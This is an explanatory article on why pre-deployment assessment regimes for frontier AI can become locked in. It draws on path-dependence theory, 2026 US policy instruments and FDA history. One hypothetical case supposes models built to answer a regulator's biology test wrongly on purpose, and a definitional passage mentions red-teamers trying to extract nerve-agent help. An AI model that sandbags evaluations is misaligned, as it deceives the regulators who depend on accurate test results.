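# Institutional lock-in in pre-deployment assessment of frontier AI

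## What is pre-deployment assessment, and what counts as lock-in?

Pre-deployment assessment is the examination of an AI model, its safeguards, or its developer before the model goes into use. The term applies mostly to frontier models, which are general-purpose systems among the most capable of their time, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Laws usually identify these models by the computation used to train them, the developer's spending, or what the models can do in tests. Developers wrote the first rules for this testing and did most of it themselves. Legislators and officials in the United States and Europe are now deciding who should do the testing, what standard they should apply, and what power they should have to stop a release.

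Regulators of drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors faced the same questions long ago, and some of their early answers proved very hard to revise. This is usually called lock-in. People can easily apply the term to any old rule they dislike, so it needs a definition strict enough to exclude some of those rules.

### The vocabulary, with a bicycle helmet

A *standard* is a written requirement, usually with a way of checking it. A bicycle helmet standard, for example, limits how hard a blow may reach the head. To test a helmet, a technician straps it onto a metal head with a sensor inside, drops both from a set height onto an anvil and reads off the peak acceleration. The US federal standard allows up to 300 times the acceleration of gravity. The test method matters as much as the limit, because a helmet can pass the test and still protect poorly in a road crash.

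*Conformity assessment* means showing that the helmet meets the standard, whoever does it. The maker can drop a few helmets from each batch and sign a declaration. A buyer, such as a bike-hire company with ten thousand helmets on order, might drop a dozen before paying. An outside laboratory with no stake in the sale can also test the helmets, although the maker often pays for the test.

The outside body may then issue a formal statement that the design meets the standard. This is *certification*, and the cyclist sees it as a mark inside the helmet. The certificate covers the design that was tested, so if the maker later switches to a cheaper foam, someone has to decide whether the certificate still holds.

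*Accreditation* is a check on the laboratory itself. In many countries, a national accreditation body checks that the laboratory calibrates its sensors and that its staff know the method. Its inspectors vouch for the laboratory's competence but not for any particular helmet.

A *licence* is permission from a public authority, without which the activity is illegal. Pilots and nuclear power stations need one. American helmet makers must meet the standard, but they do not need a licence, and no official approves each design before it goes on sale. Governments can also license the assessor. Several US bills would require private bodies called independent verification organisations (IVOs) to get a government licence before they assess AI developers.

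An *audit* examines how an organisation works. An auditor at a helmet factory, for example, reads the drop-test log, asks what happened to the batch that failed in March, and compares the answers with the company's procedures or with the law. She may not examine any helmets herself, and the factory can pass the audit while making helmets to a bad standard.

### What there is to assess in a frontier model

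Assessors of a frontier model have a choice about what to test, whereas in a helmet test the object is obvious. They can examine the model's dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, or the organisation behind it, and each requires different access and skills.

Testing for dangerous capabilities assesses what harm a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. The assessor might place the model in a copy of a company's network, instruct it to break in, and record how far it gets without help. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, applies this approach only to cyber capabilities. Its text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to build a classified benchmark of these capabilities and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models exceed the threshold.

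Safeguards are measures meant to prevent misuse of a model's capabilities. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, and securing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. Assessors test safeguards by trying to get around them. For example, they might spend a week trying to get the model to help with a nerve agent and record how long it took if they succeeded. The result applies only to the model with the safeguards in place during the test, so it no longer holds if the developer loosens a filter or publishes the weights.

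The third possible object of assessment is the organisation. The assessor reads the developer's risk framework, which sets out the dangers the company tests for and how it will respond if it finds them, and checks whether staff follow it. Legislators have converged on this object more than on any other. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine texts: six US state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the commitments AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by the developer Anthropic. All nine included duties to keep a safety protocol, assess risks, mitigate them, and publish the protocol at least in redacted form.

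Assessing these objects can lead to different conclusions about the same release. A model can be highly capable at hacking and also have excellent safeguards. A developer can fully follow its own framework and still release a model with a fault that the framework did not require anyone to look for.

The standards themselves lack detail. Under the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, IVOs would judge whether a developer's risk mitigation is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. This requirement does not define a test, so two competent assessors could read the same records and disagree without either making a mistake. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar gap in OpenAI's proposed blueprint for federal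 rules, whose severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". AI audits are arriving before the tests they need, whereas helmet regulators could write the test before arguing about certificates.

The term "pre-deployment" is also imprecise. Deployment can mean sale to the public, early access for a few partners, or use by the developer's own staff. The executive order sets its testing period by counting back from the planned release to trusted partners. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, another House proposal, would have government evaluators test models before internal or external deployment. If the danger lies in what a model does inside the company that built it, an assessment timed to the public launch comes too late.

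### The instruments in December 2026

No single law governs these assessments in the United States. The oldest federal arrangement is a set of testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute. By June 2026, according to CSIS, CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before public release.

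The White House added an accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord contained no dates, but the six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed some in early December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards, and they have no deadline for finishing their work.

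Congress has three serious proposals before it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to her release on Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision. Also on 19 November, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and the sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act a day later. All three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block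 dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues note that none of them, in its current form, would override stronger state laws.

Their prospects are uncertain. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill still pending then will lapse and need a sponsor to reintroduce it.

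The states have gone further. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three with frontier AI laws in place: California, New York and Illinois. Only Illinois requires developers to use a third-party assessor. California and New York just ask developers to disclose whether they have used one.

| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
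| CAISI testing agreements | Five developers by June 2026 | Voluntary | Signed |
| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | Binds agencies; voluntary for developers | In force; testing framework final since August |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | Six signatories; first deadlines 31 December |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 23 July 2026; revision 19 November | None yet | Before the House; revised text awaited |
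| SAFE AI Act | 2 December 2026 | None yet | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | 3 December 2026 | None yet | New Senate bill |
| California S.B. 53 | September 2025 | Binding | Law |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Binding | Law |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | 2026 | Binding | Law |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | Binding | In force; no general duty of third-party evaluation for frontier models |

The word "voluntary" in the table may be misleading. The executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the system that grew out of it a de facto licensing regime. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before each release, would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the administration kept the testing framework from the public after finishing it in August,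 as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported, and Conner found it still unpublished in October. The government also has coercive powers outside any assessment regime. On 12 June it used export controls to bar people who are not US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. A developer aware of those powers may feel pressure to agree when the government requests early access.

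### Three tests for lock-in

An arrangement is locked in when it persists even though a better one is available, because those who could change it are deterred by the cost or blocked by a veto.

A rule has persisted if it has outlasted, say, two serious attempts to revise it. Going ten years without anyone having reason to change it is not enough. The frontier AI statutes are too new to have done either, since the oldest American one dates from September 2025 and the EU Act from June 2024. Representative Jacobs promises that the SAFE AI Act "is built to adapt as the technology changes". That may be true, but a sponsor can promise that of any bill, and there will be no evidence until someone tries to revise it.

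The second test is harder to apply. "Better" has to mean better at the job the regime exists to do, and "available" has to mean that people knew of the alternative and could have used it at the time. The comparison should also include everyone's switching costs. Suppose a new assessment would save 60 million dollars a year in missed hazards and wasted effort. If switching cost 40 million once, the new assessment would be better within the first year. If switching cost 900 million and the regime had three years left, the new assessment would save only 180 million, so keeping the old one would be cheaper.

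When people keep a test even though switching would pay for itself in eight months, it is usually because those who would pay for the switch are not those who would gain from it. The third test for lock-in is whether costs or vetoes cause the old arrangement to persist. The 40 million may fall on an agency with no spare budget, while the 60 million goes to members of the public who have no say in the decision. Or a single committee may be able to block the switch. These obstacles range from retraining staff to reopening a statute, but in each case one has to show that the arrangement would probably have changed without them. If officials kept the old test because nobody told them about the new one, the cause is ignorance rather than lock-in, and telling them would fix it.

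### Four things that look like lock-in

An old helmet test that still predicts head injuries as well as any rival persists for good reason, so it does not meet the second criterion for lock-in. A comparison between an existing test and its rivals should also count predictability. A manufacturer who knows next year's test can design for it, and some rules are worth keeping partly because everyone has learned to work with them.

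Capture occurs when a regime comes to favour the interests of the industry it regulates. It can cause lock-in if the industry can veto changes, but either can easily occur without the other. Captured regulators may change their rules quickly and often, whenever the industry asks. A regime can also be locked in without capture, for example when five bodies all prefer a new test but none will adopt it first. An early version of New York's RAISE Act required third-party evaluation, but CSIS reports that the provision met fierce opposition and was dropped before the governor signed the act. Whether that was capture depends on who objected and on what grounds. It was not lock-in, because the requirement had never taken effect and there was nothing yet to persist.

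Ossification is the narrower claim that government agencies are slow to issue or revise rules because of the procedures they must follow, such as taking public comment, producing supporting analysis and defending the rules in court. If the claim is true, ossification is one of several possible causes of lock-in. It can also delay a first rule, when no earlier arrangement stands in the way. A private standards committee can be just as locked in even though it isn't subject to these procedures.

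Drift happens when a rule's text stays the same but its effect shifts because circumstances have changed. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If such a threshold became law and developers then learned to get the same capability from a tenth of the computation, models its drafters meant to cover would fall below it. Drift like this opens a gap between the rule in force and the best rule available. If the regulator can update the threshold the next spring and does, the gap is not lock-in. Lock-in begins when people see the gap and know how to close it, but cannot or will not take on the burden of doing so.

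### Two invented cases

Suppose a country passes a law requiring every frontier model to score below a set mark on 500 biology questions printed in an annex to the statute. Within two years the questions have leaked into training data, and developers have learned to produce models that deliberately answer them wrongly when tested. The agency pilots a replacement test in which each model must plan laboratory work that examiners newly devise for each assessment. The pilot flags three models that had passed the old test, and outside biologists confirm that all three were dangerous. The switch would cost 40 million and save 60 million a year.

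Only the legislature can change the annex. The chair of the relevant committee refuses to bring it up because opponents would use the occasion to reopen the law's liability clauses. The five firms with contracts to run the old questions also lobby to keep them. The agency tries twice in four years to get the annex changed and fails both times. A regulator in a neighboring country has the same list but can replace it by order, and does so in six months.

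This case meets every criterion for lock-in. The list has survived two attempts to remove it. The pilot shows that a better test exists, and the figures include the cost of switching to it. The neighbouring country is as close to a controlled comparison as we can expect. It had the same list and the same evidence but no committee chair, and the outcome was different.

Now suppose another country gives its government thirty days to assess each model before release. Ten years later, the period is still thirty days. Some academics want sixty, and point to two models whose faults emerged in their sixth week on the market. Developers object to any extension. This case superficially resembles the first, since it also has an old rule, informed critics and an industry that opposes them.

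It is at best unclear whether the second test is met, because nobody has tried a sixty-day wait. Examiners finish most of their work in twenty days. Both faults surfaced because millions of people were using the models, and another month of laboratory testing might not have found either. A longer wait would also delay fixes to models already on sale.

The third is no clearer. The agency could extend the period by an ordinary rule but has never proposed to. Its officials may be content with thirty days, or they may equally have wanted more and informally dropped the idea because they expected the developers to sue. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because a proposal dropped in anticipation of opposition leaves very little on paper. A trial in which some developers volunteered for sixty days would go a long way towards settling whether the longer period is better. Finding out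 why the agency has never proposed an extension would require its internal papers or a retired official willing to talk.

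## Why do assessment regimes become hard to change?

In the invented case of the biology questions, a committee chair and five contractors kept the old test in use. Other obstacles are harder to trace to particular people. They build up as people get used to a regime, so a switch that would have been easy in the first year is difficult by the tenth. Social scientists call this path dependence, a process in which early choices make later ones easier or harder.

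Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses "path dependence" only for processes in which each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more likely. Some writers use the phrase more loosely, for any case in which history matters. Economists call the processes Pierson describes increasing returns, and they developed much of the theory by studying machines before political scientists applied it to government.

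### Keyboards and test methods

The typewriter keyboard is a well-known example of lock-in. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his prototype until the typebars jammed less often, which produced something close to the QWERTY layout. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, estimates that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rivals soon sold typewriters that had no typebars to jam. Some of these had a layout whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without typebars began offering QWERTY as well.

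David explains this by pointing out that an office needed a typist as well as a typewriter. Touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, and its teachers used Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the start. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, trainees had more reason to learn QWERTY, which in turn gave offices more reason to buy the machines. By then manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists' habits were hard to unlearn, so manufacturers built keyboards to suit the typists.

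A test method for AI models becomes hard to replace once assessors and officials have learned to use it. Suppose assessors spend two years learning one way of measuring a model's hacking ability, while officials learn to read its scores. A developer with a better method will still prepare its records in the form the assessors know, because that is easier than retraining them.

Pierson borrows the economist W. Brian Arthur's list of four conditions that produce increasing returns, and all four are easy to imagine in AI testing. A secure laboratory for bioweapons tests costs about the same to build whether examiners use it to test one model or fifty. Examiners get faster and more perceptive with practice. A score is more useful if other models have taken the same test, because officials can then compare them. A developer that expects a method to become official will adopt it early, which makes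 that outcome more likely.

The economic historian Douglass North extended the argument from machines to institutions in 1990. As Pierson relates it, a law encourages people to form organisations suited to it, and those organisations then give rise to further institutions that fit. North observed that if the rules reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. Likewise, if an assessment regime rewards tidy paperwork, developers will build large, skilled departments to produce it, and they will have something to lose if the regime starts to reward anything else.

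Habits of communication also make assessment regimes harder to change. In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, David (1994) compares an organisation's codes and channels of information to long-lived capital equipment. If everyone in a company knows that a "high" cyber score means the security team holds the release and phones officials in Washington, a new scale with different labels will leave them unsure for a while who should phone whom.

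### Two methods, five developers

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) presents a simple model of increasing returns among rival technologies, which also applies to test methods. In the test-method version, developers arrive one at a time, choose method A or method B, and keep it. Half prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each earlier adopter of a method adds r units to its value for the next developer, because there are more trained assessors and more results for comparison.

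Take a developer who would value A at 8 and B at 10 if nobody had chosen yet. Once n_A developers have adopted A and n_B have adopted B, the comparison is between

A: 8 + r × n_A

B: 10 + r × n_B

A is worth more than B when r × (n_A − n_B) is more than 2, which means A's lead must exceed 2/r. If r is 0.5, the lead must exceed four. With six adopters of A and one of B, for instance, A is worth 11 and B 10.5, so even a developer who prefers B will choose A. Every later developer will do the same, and the lead can only grow. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online restatement, describes this as a point of no return.

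Before one method locks in, the lead follows a random walk. Arthur showed that with an unlimited supply of adopters, one method will eventually take over, but even an observer who knows everyone's preferences cannot predict which. The winner may be the worse method. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Page credits the model with showing that markets choose the best technology only under certain conditions, where economists had assumed they did so as a rule.

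The model also shows that reversing a lead takes a larger subsidy as the lead grows. When A leads by five, a developer who prefers B needs a subsidy of only a little over half a unit to choose it. When A leads by twenty, the same developer needs more than eight. Arthur therefore advised governments with a clear favourite to intervene on its behalf at the outset. He also warned that a technology's eventual merits may be hard to judge. This makes early intervention difficult, because officials know least about those merits at the stage when they have the most influence.

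Frontier AI has a limited number of adopters, and CAISI's testing agreements covered only five developers. If r is 0.5, lock-in cannot happen among five developers, because it requires a lead of five, and by then all of them have already chosen the same method out of preference. Lock-in becomes possible when developers gain more from using the same method as others. The table applies Arthur's rule to five developers who each prefer their own method by 2 units, and gives the chance that one method becomes unbeatable before all five have chosen.

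| Gain per earlier adopter (r) | Lead needed | Chance of lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | None |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1 in 4 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 3 in 4 |
| 3 | 1 | Certain |

In the bottom row, the first developer to choose settles the matter for everyone.

However, it may be better to count assessments than developers, because each assessment is an adoption if a method gains value from accumulated results. Five developers releasing four models a year would make twenty choices a year. With r at 0.5, random choices between two methods take 25 choices on average to produce a lead of five, so one method would win in about fifteen months. One company's choices are hardly independent, but the result is similar if each company sticks to its favourite method. If three companies use one method and two use the other, the majority's lead grows by four a year and also reaches five in about fifteen months.

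Lock-in is also easier to escape when few developers are involved. Five companies can agree to change methods together, or a regulator can order them all to switch on the same day. Pierson notes that the British government did something similar when it moved the country to metric units, where the main difficulty was getting everyone to move at once. He doubts that governments will do this often when the switch itself is expensive. With only a handful of developers and a regulator that can give orders, coordination is probably the smallest obstacle, and getting the regulator to order the change is harder.

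### Why politics makes it worse

A government's testing regime has no direct competitors, since a developer cannot satisfy one government by passing another's test. A firm with a bad product, by contrast, tends to lose customers to a firm with a better one. Pierson argues that political institutions typically lack this kind of competition and are also worse than firms at learning from mistakes. Firms can judge their decisions by prices and profits, whereas officials often cannot tell whether a policy is working. If ten years of testing pass without a catastrophe, the tests may have prevented one, or the models may have been harmless.

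Reports of faults can also fail to reach the regulator. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a company that has built its work around one vendor's AI and faces high switching costs. (The paper also uses "lock-in" for this dependence on a supplier, which is separate from the difficulty of revising rules.) Such a company has less reason to look for faults, because it could do little about them. In a worked example, cutting the switching cost from 9 units to 1 raises monitoring from 0.03 to 0.10 and lowers expected harm from 0.37 to 0.27. The inputs are assumed, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but do not measure it. If this mechanism operates in practice, a regulator who relies on customers' reports will be late to learn that a standard has become outdated.

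Elections further shorten politicians' time horizons. Pierson recalls David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, who reportedly refused to use political capital on the long-term finances of Social Security because they were "some other guy's problem". A politician who replaces a test faces the retraining costs and complaints now, while the benefit may come under a successor.

People who benefit from a rule can also use their position to strengthen it. Assessors licensed to run the official test might do this. Pierson adds that when power becomes very uneven, the weaker side stops fighting openly because it expects to lose. That may be why the agency with the thirty-day limit never proposed a longer one.

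His argument is mostly deductive. He gives good reasons to expect path dependence in politics and illustrates them with long-lived parties and associations, but he does not count how often a regulatory regime stays in place when a better one is available.

### Rules that legislators make hard to change

Some obstacles are deliberate. The political scientist Terry Moe started from the fact that today's majority may lose the next election. If it leaves an agency free to adapt, its opponents may later adapt the agency to their own ends. So it writes detailed rules that tie everyone's hands, and designers "purposely create structures that even they cannot control", in a line of Moe's that Pierson quotes. In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), Moe added that opponents usually have a say in the design as well, and use it to weaken the agency from the start. (Binding later officials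 can also be useful, since people invest more readily when a government cannot easily go back on its word.)

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) that legislators can influence an agency through its procedures, even though they cannot watch every decision it makes. They can decide who must receive notice of a new rule, who may comment, and what evidence the agency has to produce. If they choose well, the procedure will keep favouring the groups behind the law long after its sponsors have retired. A frontier AI law might, for example, require the regulator to consult developers and publish a cost estimate before changing any test. Developers would then have early warning of every change and a document to challenge in court.

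Legislators probably cannot aim procedures this accurately. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined public comments on a reform of the fees that Medicare, the US health programme for older people, pays to doctors. The agency responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall than to those the reform was supposed to benefit. This evidence comes from one reform in one agency, but it suggests that a comment procedure may help whoever has most to lose from a change, regardless of what legislators intended. That would make old standards harder to revise.

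Vetoes can also make an assessment regime hard to change. In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis argues that the difficulty of a change depends on whose agreement it requires and how far apart their preferences are. Adding another player with a veto never makes change easier, and it makes change harder when that player wants something outside the range of what the others want.

Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and two committees must both agree to any amendment. One prefers a threshold of 10²⁵ and the other 10²⁷. Each will reject a move away from its own preference, so the threshold stays at 10²⁶. Then developers learn to get the same capability from a tenth of the computation, and the committees lower their preferred thresholds to 10²⁴ and 10²⁶. The laxer committee now wants what the law already has, so it blocks every amendment. The rule has become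 far weaker than the stricter committee ever accepted, and efficiency will have to improve further before both committees want to lower the threshold.

A bill in the US Congress has to get past committees, both chambers and the president. These hurdles delay a first statute, and they will also make it hard to amend or repeal once it has passed.

### How often should a standard change?

Even an agency that faced no vetoes would not revise its standards every week. The model below, which was created for this reference and does not come from a published study, illustrates the trade-off.

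Suppose officials can bring a standard fully up to date at a cost of K, and that after each revision it falls behind the technology at a steady rate v. After t years the gap is vt. The loss per year is c times the square of the gap, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss.

If officials revise every T years, the loss over one interval is the sum of c(vt)² from the first day to the last, which comes to cv²T³/3. Adding the cost of one revision and dividing by T gives the average cost per year:

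cv²T²/3 + K/T

A longer interval increases the loss but spreads the cost of revision over more years. The average is lowest where the two effects balance, which is where 2cv²T/3 equals K/T². Solving for T gives the best interval:

T = (3K / 2cv²)^(1/3)

With c = 1, v = 1 and K = 18, the best interval is the cube root of 27, or three years. The average cost is then 9 a year, of which 6 comes from revisions and 3 from using an outdated standard. Revising a year too early or too late raises the average cost only a little, to 10.3 for a two-year interval and 9.8 for a four-year interval.

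If the technology moves twice as fast, the best interval between revisions falls to about 1.9 years. An agency that kept to its three-year timetable would incur costs of 18 a year, against 14.3 at the new optimum. Reducing the cost of a revision shortens the interval less than proportionately. To halve the interval at a given v, the agency would have to cut that cost to an eighth, from 18 to 2.25. A ten per cent cut would bring each revision forward by only about five weeks.

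These intervals are based on the assumption that the decision-maker counts all the costs. Suppose instead that the responsible official bears the full cost of revision but only an eighth of the loss, because the rest falls on the public. The best interval for her is then six years, which raises the total cost to everyone from 9 to 15 a year. A standard is locked in if it is five years old because nobody in charge feels the damage, whereas a two-year-old standard that is somewhat out of date may just not be due for revision yet.

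The model leaves out several factors, including the value of predictability. AI capabilities can jump, and regulators rarely know how fast a standard is falling behind. A revision takes time and may miss its target. K may rise the longer people use a standard, as the typists' retraining costs did, and a single veto can make revision impossible. The result also depends on squaring the gap. If the loss were proportional to the gap, the same numbers would give a best interval of six years.

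### Is harmful lock-in rare?

Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that lock-in to an avoidable error is much rarer than the literature implies. Persistence may be harmless, as when a man parts his hair on the left all his life because he happened to start there. A choice may also turn out badly even though it was reasonable given what people knew at the time. They think economists should worry only about errors that people could have avoided or that are still worth correcting. In their view, the evidence for path dependence comes largely from the first two kinds of case, and writers then use it to make avoidable error seem common.

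In *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) criticize a numerical example from Arthur's later work. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and B is worth 4, but B's value grows three times as fast with each adoption. The two are equal after 30 adoptions, and after 100 B is worth 34 and A 20. If newcomers consider only current values, they all pick A. Liebowitz and Margolis object that somebody would notice the opportunity. By their arithmetic, an owner of B who expected 100 adopters could profitably spend up to 2,090 units on attracting the early ones, compared with 1,450 for an owner of A. If nobody owns the technology, they suggest that the adopters could agree among themselves to choose the better one.

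Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the history. David had cited US Navy experiments in which the gains from retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard covered the cost within ten days. They found that Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak had supervised the Navy study, and that other studies gave his keyboard little or no advantage. In home video, Sony's Betamax had a two-year start on VHS but lost because VHS tapes could record for longer.

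This seriously weakens the famous examples. The history of the typewriter keyboard is still a good account of how a standard spreads and persists, but it is weak evidence that people are stuck with a bad one. David, in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, replied that the critics had presumed the wrong policy implications. He also suggested that economists' resistance to his ideas was itself a case of lock-in, which may be true but is not evidence that the Dvorak keyboard is faster.

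The objection is much weaker when applied to laws. It assumes that an entrepreneur can profit by correcting the error, but as Pierson points out in his reply, nobody can patent a better licensing statute or raise venture capital against the accidents it would prevent. Liebowitz and Margolis largely accept this, describing themselves as "less sanguine" about legal rules that grow out of earlier ones, since politicians gain votes from a better solution but cannot simply sell it.

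Work by Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein on state statutes for limited liability companies offers some evidence that early laws do not always lock in. The states moved towards uniform provisions, but the earliest version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one. If the same holds for frontier AI, California's early start may matter less than one would expect. Lock-in is less likely in company law, though, because a business can register in whichever state has the law it likes, which gives legislators a reason to copy good ideas. A developer with customers in California cannot avoid the state's AI law by registering elsewhere.

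The objection should be strongest where developers choose their own test methods, because developers are few and rich and would gain directly from a cheaper or more informative test. It is weakest where a statute prescribes the test and its faults harm the public.

### Change without repeal

A regime can also change a great deal while its founding text stays in force. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), the political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen describe four ways institutions change. The most obvious is displacement, in which new rules replace old ones, as would happen if a federal statute overrode California's AI law.

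Layering means adding new rules beside existing ones. The White House accord of September 2026 did this when it promised external auditors without ending CAISI's testing agreements. Reformers often prefer layering because defenders of the old rule have less reason to fight it. Developers may then have to answer to two sets of examiners, and an outdated test can remain in use for years alongside a better one.

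In conversion, officials use an existing rule for a new purpose. The US government came close to this when it used export controls to restrict access to Mythos and Fable. Congress had not passed a law on who may use a frontier model, but the administration could apply an existing law on exports.

Drift is the easiest kind of change to overlook, because the rule's text stays the same. Jacob Hacker described it in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), a study of American social policy. Conservatives mostly failed to repeal the big social programmes, but the programmes did not keep up with changes in jobs and families, so they covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced. Opponents could get much of what they wanted by blocking updates, which is far easier than winning a majority for repeal. A developer who dislikes a compute threshold could do the same by opposing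 every update to it.

How a rule changes depends largely on who can block a formal amendment and how much freedom officials have in applying the existing text. Officials can change the standard for cyber capabilities under Executive Order 14409 without amending the order, but they cannot change a number written into a statute. Where a rule gives officials little freedom and many people can veto changes to it, Hacker expected drift, whereas Mahoney and Thelen expected layering. A statutory compute threshold could easily undergo drift, covering fewer of the dangerous models each year, and then layering, when legislators who cannot agree to amend it pass a second rule alongside it.

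## Where do assessment regimes get their first form?

Early choices matter a great deal in the theory of path dependence, so it is important who makes them and what they have to work with. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) warned the state's officials that early decisions about governing a technology can create lasting path dependencies, as they did with the internet.

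A disaster or a scare often creates the demand for an assessment regime and determines how quickly it is drafted, and the people drafting it use whatever staff, tests and legal forms already exist. American drug regulation developed this way twice. Nuclear licensing did not follow a disaster, so it shows how much existing technology and expertise can determine a regime's form on their own.

### Two drug disasters

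Before 1938, an American company could sell most new medicines without showing them to any official, because the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the government inspect and remove medicines only after they had reached the market. In the autumn of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison, and the company had checked the mixture for flavour but not for toxicity. The mixture killed more than a hundred people, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because the label said "elixir", which falsely implied that the liquid contained alcohol.

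A bill to replace the 1906 Act had been stuck in Congress since 1933. It dealt with labels, cosmetics and false claims, but did not provide for officials to review new drugs before sale. Legislators added that review after the deaths. Under the 1938 Act, a manufacturer had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it after sixty days unless the agency objected. Legislators had models to follow. In 1902, after contaminated antitoxin killed children in St. Louis, Congress had begun requiring licences for vaccines and similar products, and the American Medical Association had run a voluntary review of manufacturers' evidence for decades.

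The second disaster happened mostly outside the US. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 babies worldwide. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had kept it off the US market by repeatedly telling the manufacturer that its application was incomplete. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over its prices, and his drug bill was in trouble in Congress when newspapers told Kelsey's story in July 1962. An amended version became law within three months.

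The new law was only partly a response to the thalidomide disaster. The drug was unsafe, and the FDA could already refuse unsafe drugs, as Kelsey had shown. The 1962 amendments did end automatic approval. They also gave the agency more control over experiments on people, in direct response to the thousands of Americans who had received thalidomide in loosely run trials. But their most important requirement, that companies prove a drug effective through "adequate and well-controlled investigations", came from Kefauver's bill, which predated the scandal. The final law left out his proposals on prices and patents.

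*Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, argues that the agency's reviewers had already begun to weigh effectiveness during the 1950s, so Congress was partly writing existing practice into law. The disaster determined when Congress acted, but much of what it enacted came from a pending bill and the habits of the agency's staff.

### How three phases became the route to approval

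The FDA described three phases of trials in rules on experimental drugs that it issued in 1963; neither Act mentions them. In phase one, researchers usually give the drug to a small number of healthy people to look for toxic effects. In phase two they try it on patients, and in phase three on a larger number of patients, to measure both safety and benefit. The phases are used in nearly every branch of medicine, but *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) attributes much of the agency's thinking about them to cancer research, especially at the National Cancer Institute.

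The procedure then attracted the kind of investment Pierson's account of increasing returns would predict. Contractors sell trials by phase, and investors value a small drug company largely by the phase its best product has reached. European regulators had long accepted cheaper experiments and summaries in place of full data. Europe moved towards the American approach, even though competition might have been expected to lower American standards to European levels.

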